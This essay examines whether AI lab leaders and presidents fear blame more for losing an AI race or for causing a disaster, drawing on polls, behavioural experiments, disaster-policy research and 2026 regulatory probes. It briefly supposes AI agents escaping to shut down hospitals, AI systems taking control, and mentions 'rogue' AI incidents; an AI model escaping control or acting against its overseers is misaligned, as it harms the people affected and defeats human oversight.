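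The wording of the question matters a great deal, though. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 poll in which voters chose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but the question didn't include the possibility that being careful might mean falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a poll that did include it. In that poll, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. The polls had different respondents and were taken at different times, but the contrast suggests that much of the support for caution depends on the country keeping its lead.

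A president who agreed to a limit that also bound China would avoid this problem and probably please most voters. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, although the institute favours such rules and chose the alternatives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), conducted five weeks before the midterm elections, found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI.

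President Trump has nevertheless opposed slowing down, because he thinks China would gain an advantage. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI. Most of that disapproval may reflect general dissatisfaction with him rather than a penalty for racing, because 61 percent of voters disapproved of his overall performance as president in that month's Quinnipiac University Poll. Voters also don't see an obvious alternative. When Labow's pollsters asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

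All these polls were taken before anything had gone wrong. Someone who favours a pause today may still turn against the president who ordered it if China then announces a better model, as many Americans turned against Eisenhower's government after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. A president deciding whether to slow down has to guess how voters would react to such an announcement, and the only direct evidence is the poll in which they were split.

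## Who is blamed when many racers contribute to one disaster?

A president who slows down and then loses the lead to China will find it hard to share the blame, but if several racers help cause a disaster, each leader can blame the others. In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the name "problem of many hands" to the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* adds that a large, complicated project can do harm through a combination of factors nobody anticipated. An AI race could have both problems, since several companies set its pace and nobody fully understands the systems they build.

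### How blame can thin out

Suppose AI agents from three companies, each released after too little testing, react to one another in an unexpected way and shut down payment systems around the world. No company's agents would have done any damage on their own. The public might give each chief executive a third of the blame. If the shutdown needed all three companies' mistakes, the public could just as reasonably blame each chief executive in full, because blame, unlike a bill for damages, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Whether more contributors means less blame for each one therefore depends on how people react.

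In other disasters, nobody may know who contributed. Doubt about whose model helped a terrorist would protect a company from voters and journalists as well as from courts. The excuse that a rival's model would have helped just as much would also protect it, and in a close race this may be true.

A long delay between a decision and the harm that follows also protects leaders from blame. If a company publishes a model and somebody turns it into a weapon four years later, the chief executive may have retired and the president who encouraged the release may have left office.

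If a disaster killed everyone or AI systems took control, courts, voters and boards could not punish the people responsible. Leaders would still have a very strong reason to avoid such a disaster, because it would probably kill them too, but fear of blame would not add to that reason.

### Eight people and eight mice

People behave worse when they think their own choice won't matter. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) had 252 people, mainly students, choose between taking €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money.

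The other 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight of the group's mice died. Nobody knew what the others had chosen. Of the 128 people, 58.6 percent took the money, and every mouse died.

Refusing the money in a group saved the mice only if the seven other members refused it too. At the rates in the experiment, the chance that all seven would refuse was about 0.2 percent. The median participant estimated it at 10 percent, and people who thought their choice was more likely to matter were less likely to take the money. In a group, one person's choice could also kill eight mice instead of one, which should have made people more careful. Falk and colleagues estimate from their model that only about 9 percent would have taken the money if they had decided alone about all eight.

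The effect appeared again when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer. Groups became more selfish when they repeated the game. When members decided in turn, hardly anyone donated after learning that an earlier member had taken the money.

A lab in Polborn's model is in much the same position as a member of one of these groups, because one reckless player is enough to cause the disaster. But in Gan's model, one careful lab lowers the risk somewhat, so "somebody else will do it anyway" is only partly true.

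But the experiment measured how people excuse themselves, and other people may not accept the excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide huge losses at the energy company Enron. Fastow said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse what he did. He served a six-year prison sentence. The thought that a rival would do the same could therefore persuade an AI executive to go ahead, but it might not protect the executive afterwards.

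### Letting somebody else decide

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) gave victims the chance to punish, to test whether they would accept an excuse. Each group of four students in Zurich had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 each. The first player could choose a fair division, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for the first and second players and 1 point each for the other two. The first player could also pass the decision to the second. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to 7 points away from anyone in the group.

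In another version, the first player could let a die decide, with a 40 percent chance of the unfair division. The table shows how many points the players lost on average when the division was unfair.

| Who chose the unfair division | Loss to first player | Loss to second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Second player, after the first passed on the decision | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
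| First player, in the version with a die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Delegating the decision reduced the first player's punishment by more than two thirds, and many first players seem to have expected this. Only 17 percent delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56 percent did when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. When the same people played ten times, victims kept sparing first players who delegated, and first players delegated more often in the later rounds.

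The total column shows that the blame moved to the second player without shrinking. The total shrank only when the first player left the decision to a die, which nobody can punish. Even then, a first player who risked an unfair result lost nearly two thirds as much as one who chose it directly.

If people judged AI companies in the same way, a leader who could point to a guilty rival might receive little of the punishment, and the rival most of it. A leader who could point only to bad luck, such as an AI system that behaved unpredictably, should still expect much of the blame. In a shared AI disaster, however, several companies would contribute to one harm, and the victims would have to decide whom to punish. Neither experiment tested this situation. Falk and colleagues studied many contributors but did not include punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher included punishment, but only one person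 made the final choice.

### Do voters give credit for prevention?

A leader who prevents a disaster by slowing down has no visible result to point to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found signs of this problem when they compared American spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness before one. Yet the researchers estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness avoided about $15 in damage. According to Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

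Voters may have good reasons for withholding credit for prevention. In a 2019 model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, politicians know better than voters whether prevention is needed, and corrupt politicians can profit from it even when it isn't. A voter who sees money going into a flood wall can't tell whether the wall is useful or a favour to a builder. Disaster relief is easier to judge because voters receive it themselves.

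In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year, to choose between hypothetical candidates who had taken different measures. People gave more credit for relief efforts than for prevention efforts, but they valued prevention about as much as relief when they learned that the prevention had worked.

Surveys in the United States also find plenty of support for prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* describes a survey of 3,000 Americans by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg, in which 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. Georgia Tech also reports that when Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median allocation to preparedness was $48 million. At the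 federal government's ratio, preparedness would have received about $3 million.

These surveys don't refute Healy and Malhotra, since people who favour prevention when a pollster asks about it can still forget it when they vote. Short and his colleagues answer that Americans also support prevention in referendums. But voters in a referendum on flood defences decide only that issue, while in a presidential election they also judge the economy and everything else the government has done.

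Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in which voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, but legislators were more willing to spend on relief. Blame asymmetry depends on what leaders expect, so a president who believes that voters give no credit for prevention has the same reason to neglect it whether or not that is true.

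It would be harder to earn credit for slowing an AI race than for building a flood wall. People in Malawi find out almost every year whether their flood defences work, but a pause that prevented a catastrophe would look just like one that prevented nothing. Voters would also have the problem Gailmard and Patty describe, because AI companies know more about the danger than the public and may profit from the rules they ask for.

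A warning might not change this. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had been through a natural disaster were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness, but support changed when people learned how much damage a measure would prevent and what it would cost. Nobody can yet estimate these figures for AI with much confidence.

### Whom do people blame for AI accidents?

Most AI accidents so far have had an identifiable culprit, but this hasn't guaranteed much of a response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in a public database compiled mostly from news reports. The database's editors had marked responses to only 48 of them, and only five of those responses were official statements volunteered by the organisation responsible.

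Organisations often blamed somebody else. When journalists accused *Sports Illustrated* of running articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said another company had supplied the articles and promised that humans had written them. When a sepsis-detection system made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

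In 45 percent of all incidents, a single organisation had both developed and used the AI system, which should make it easy to know whom to blame. Such incidents made up only 33 percent of those with a response. With 48 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a clear culprit led to more accountability.

Some of the strongest public demands for action followed incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible. Most of these incidents involved fake images or voices. In 2023, parents at a New Jersey high school learned that students had apparently shared AI-generated nude pictures of their classmates. The police never recovered an image, but parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about the dangers, and there were calls for new laws.

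Even without a known culprit, people turned to the school and to lawmakers, who hadn't made the pictures but could do something about them. After an AI disaster with many contributors, the public might likewise demand strict new rules without punishing any of the leaders who helped cause it. A leader who cared only about keeping their job would have little to fear from that response.

The database reflects what journalists cover and what its editors choose to add, so we can't use it to estimate how often companies escape blame. Most of its incidents also did far less harm than a catastrophe would.

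Officials reacted more forcefully in 2026. In June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). That summer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public in September amid scrutiny of security incidents not previously known to the public (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

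*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The FTC's chairman also helps lead a federal group that has told AI companies to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives.

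The agencies knew whom to question, and the demand for testimony covered individual executives as well as their companies. But the pressure did little visible harm to Anthropic, whose record share sale went ahead 24 days later. A demand for evidence isn't a punishment, and an investigation can take years. The companies' incidents had also done little damage. An accident that killed thousands of people would surely bring a harsher response, as long as officials could tell who was responsible.

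### Which disasters would have a culprit?

Some AI disasters would be easy to trace to one company, and others would be nearly impossible. The table gives some invented examples.

| Disaster | How easily could people name a culprit? | Whom would they probably blame? |
|---|---|---|
| One company's agents escape and shut down hospitals | Easily, if the company's records survive | The company and its chief executive |
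| A terrorist designs a virus with help from an AI model | Only if investigators learn which model it was | The terrorist, and perhaps the developer |
| Several companies' agents together cause a financial crash | With difficulty | Regulators or the whole industry |
| People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back | Hardly at all, because no single decision caused it | Nobody in particular |
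| AI kills everyone | Nobody is left to ask | Nobody |

Companies' disclosures to investors fit this pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and for 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

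In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because companies disclose harms that somebody can make them pay for. People can complain or sue when a company violates their privacy, but harm to the public rarely gives any one person a claim.

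This is only indirect evidence about blame, because companies report what they think matters to investors. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private. A catastrophe would differ from disinformation because it would have millions of identifiable victims. They would want somebody to blame, but they might not be able to find out who was responsible.

Even when one company is plainly at fault, its rivals may escape blame for their part in the race. Suppose five labs all cut their testing to keep up with one another, and one has an accident. The public would probably punish the head of that lab and spare the heads of the other four, who took the same risk but were luckier.

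This is unfair, but it may not weaken the labs' reasons for caution very much. A lab that cuts its testing mainly raises the chance of its own accident, so its head can still expect most of the blame for the added danger. Those reasons weaken more if the public spreads the blame for any accident over the whole industry, because the head of each lab then expects only part of the blame for the danger that lab adds. Each lab in Gan's model similarly counts only part of the loss.

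### Comparing the two punishments

Suppose the head of an AI lab is deciding whether to wait six weeks before training the next model. Waiting raises the chance that a rival wins by *a* and lowers the chance of a disaster by *b*. If the leader expects a punishment *L* after losing and *M* after a disaster, fear of punishment favours waiting only when

*bM* > *aL*.

Gan's baseline gives rough values for *a* and *b*. If one of three evenly matched labs waits six weeks, its chance of winning falls by about 2.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe falls by about 1 point. For waiting to be worthwhile, the leader therefore has to expect at least 2.5 times as much punishment for a disaster as for losing.

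In an invented example, dismissal counts as 100 points of punishment. A leader who loses the race has a 20 percent chance of dismissal, so the expected punishment for losing is 20 points. Fear of punishment then favours waiting only if the leader expects more than 50 points of punishment after a disaster.

| Kind of disaster | Expected punishment after it | Punishment avoided by waiting | Punishment added by waiting |
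|---|---|---|---|
| One lab clearly at fault: 90 percent chance of prison, three times as bad as dismissal | 270 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Several labs at fault: 20 percent chance of dismissal | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nobody left to punish anyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the leader expects the same punishment for a disaster as for losing, but fear of punishment still favours speed because waiting raises the chance of losing more than it lowers the chance of a disaster. A leader can therefore have a personal reason to race even without a blame asymmetry.

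The less likely a disaster is, the heavier the punishment for it has to be. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, six weeks of waiting would lower it by less than 0.3 percentage points. The leader would have to expect about nine times as much punishment for a disaster as for losing. With these numbers, only the threat of prison after a traceable accident would be enough to make the leader wait.

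The comparison leaves out a leader's conscience and fear of dying, which both favour waiting. It also leaves out any credit for preventing a disaster, though leaders might reasonably expect little.

The answer for real leaders depends on quantities that nobody has measured. There are figures for how often ordinary companies dismiss their chief executives, but not for how often AI companies dismiss theirs for being careful and falling behind. Nor does anyone know how voters, boards and prosecutors would divide the blame if several AI companies contributed to one disaster, or how much of it would reach a leader who had already left office. The values of *a* and *b* come from a model whose assumptions are partly illustrative. It would be easier to ask the people who run AI companies and governments which punishment they expect to be worse, and their answers would be useful because they will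 act on what they expect even if they are wrong.
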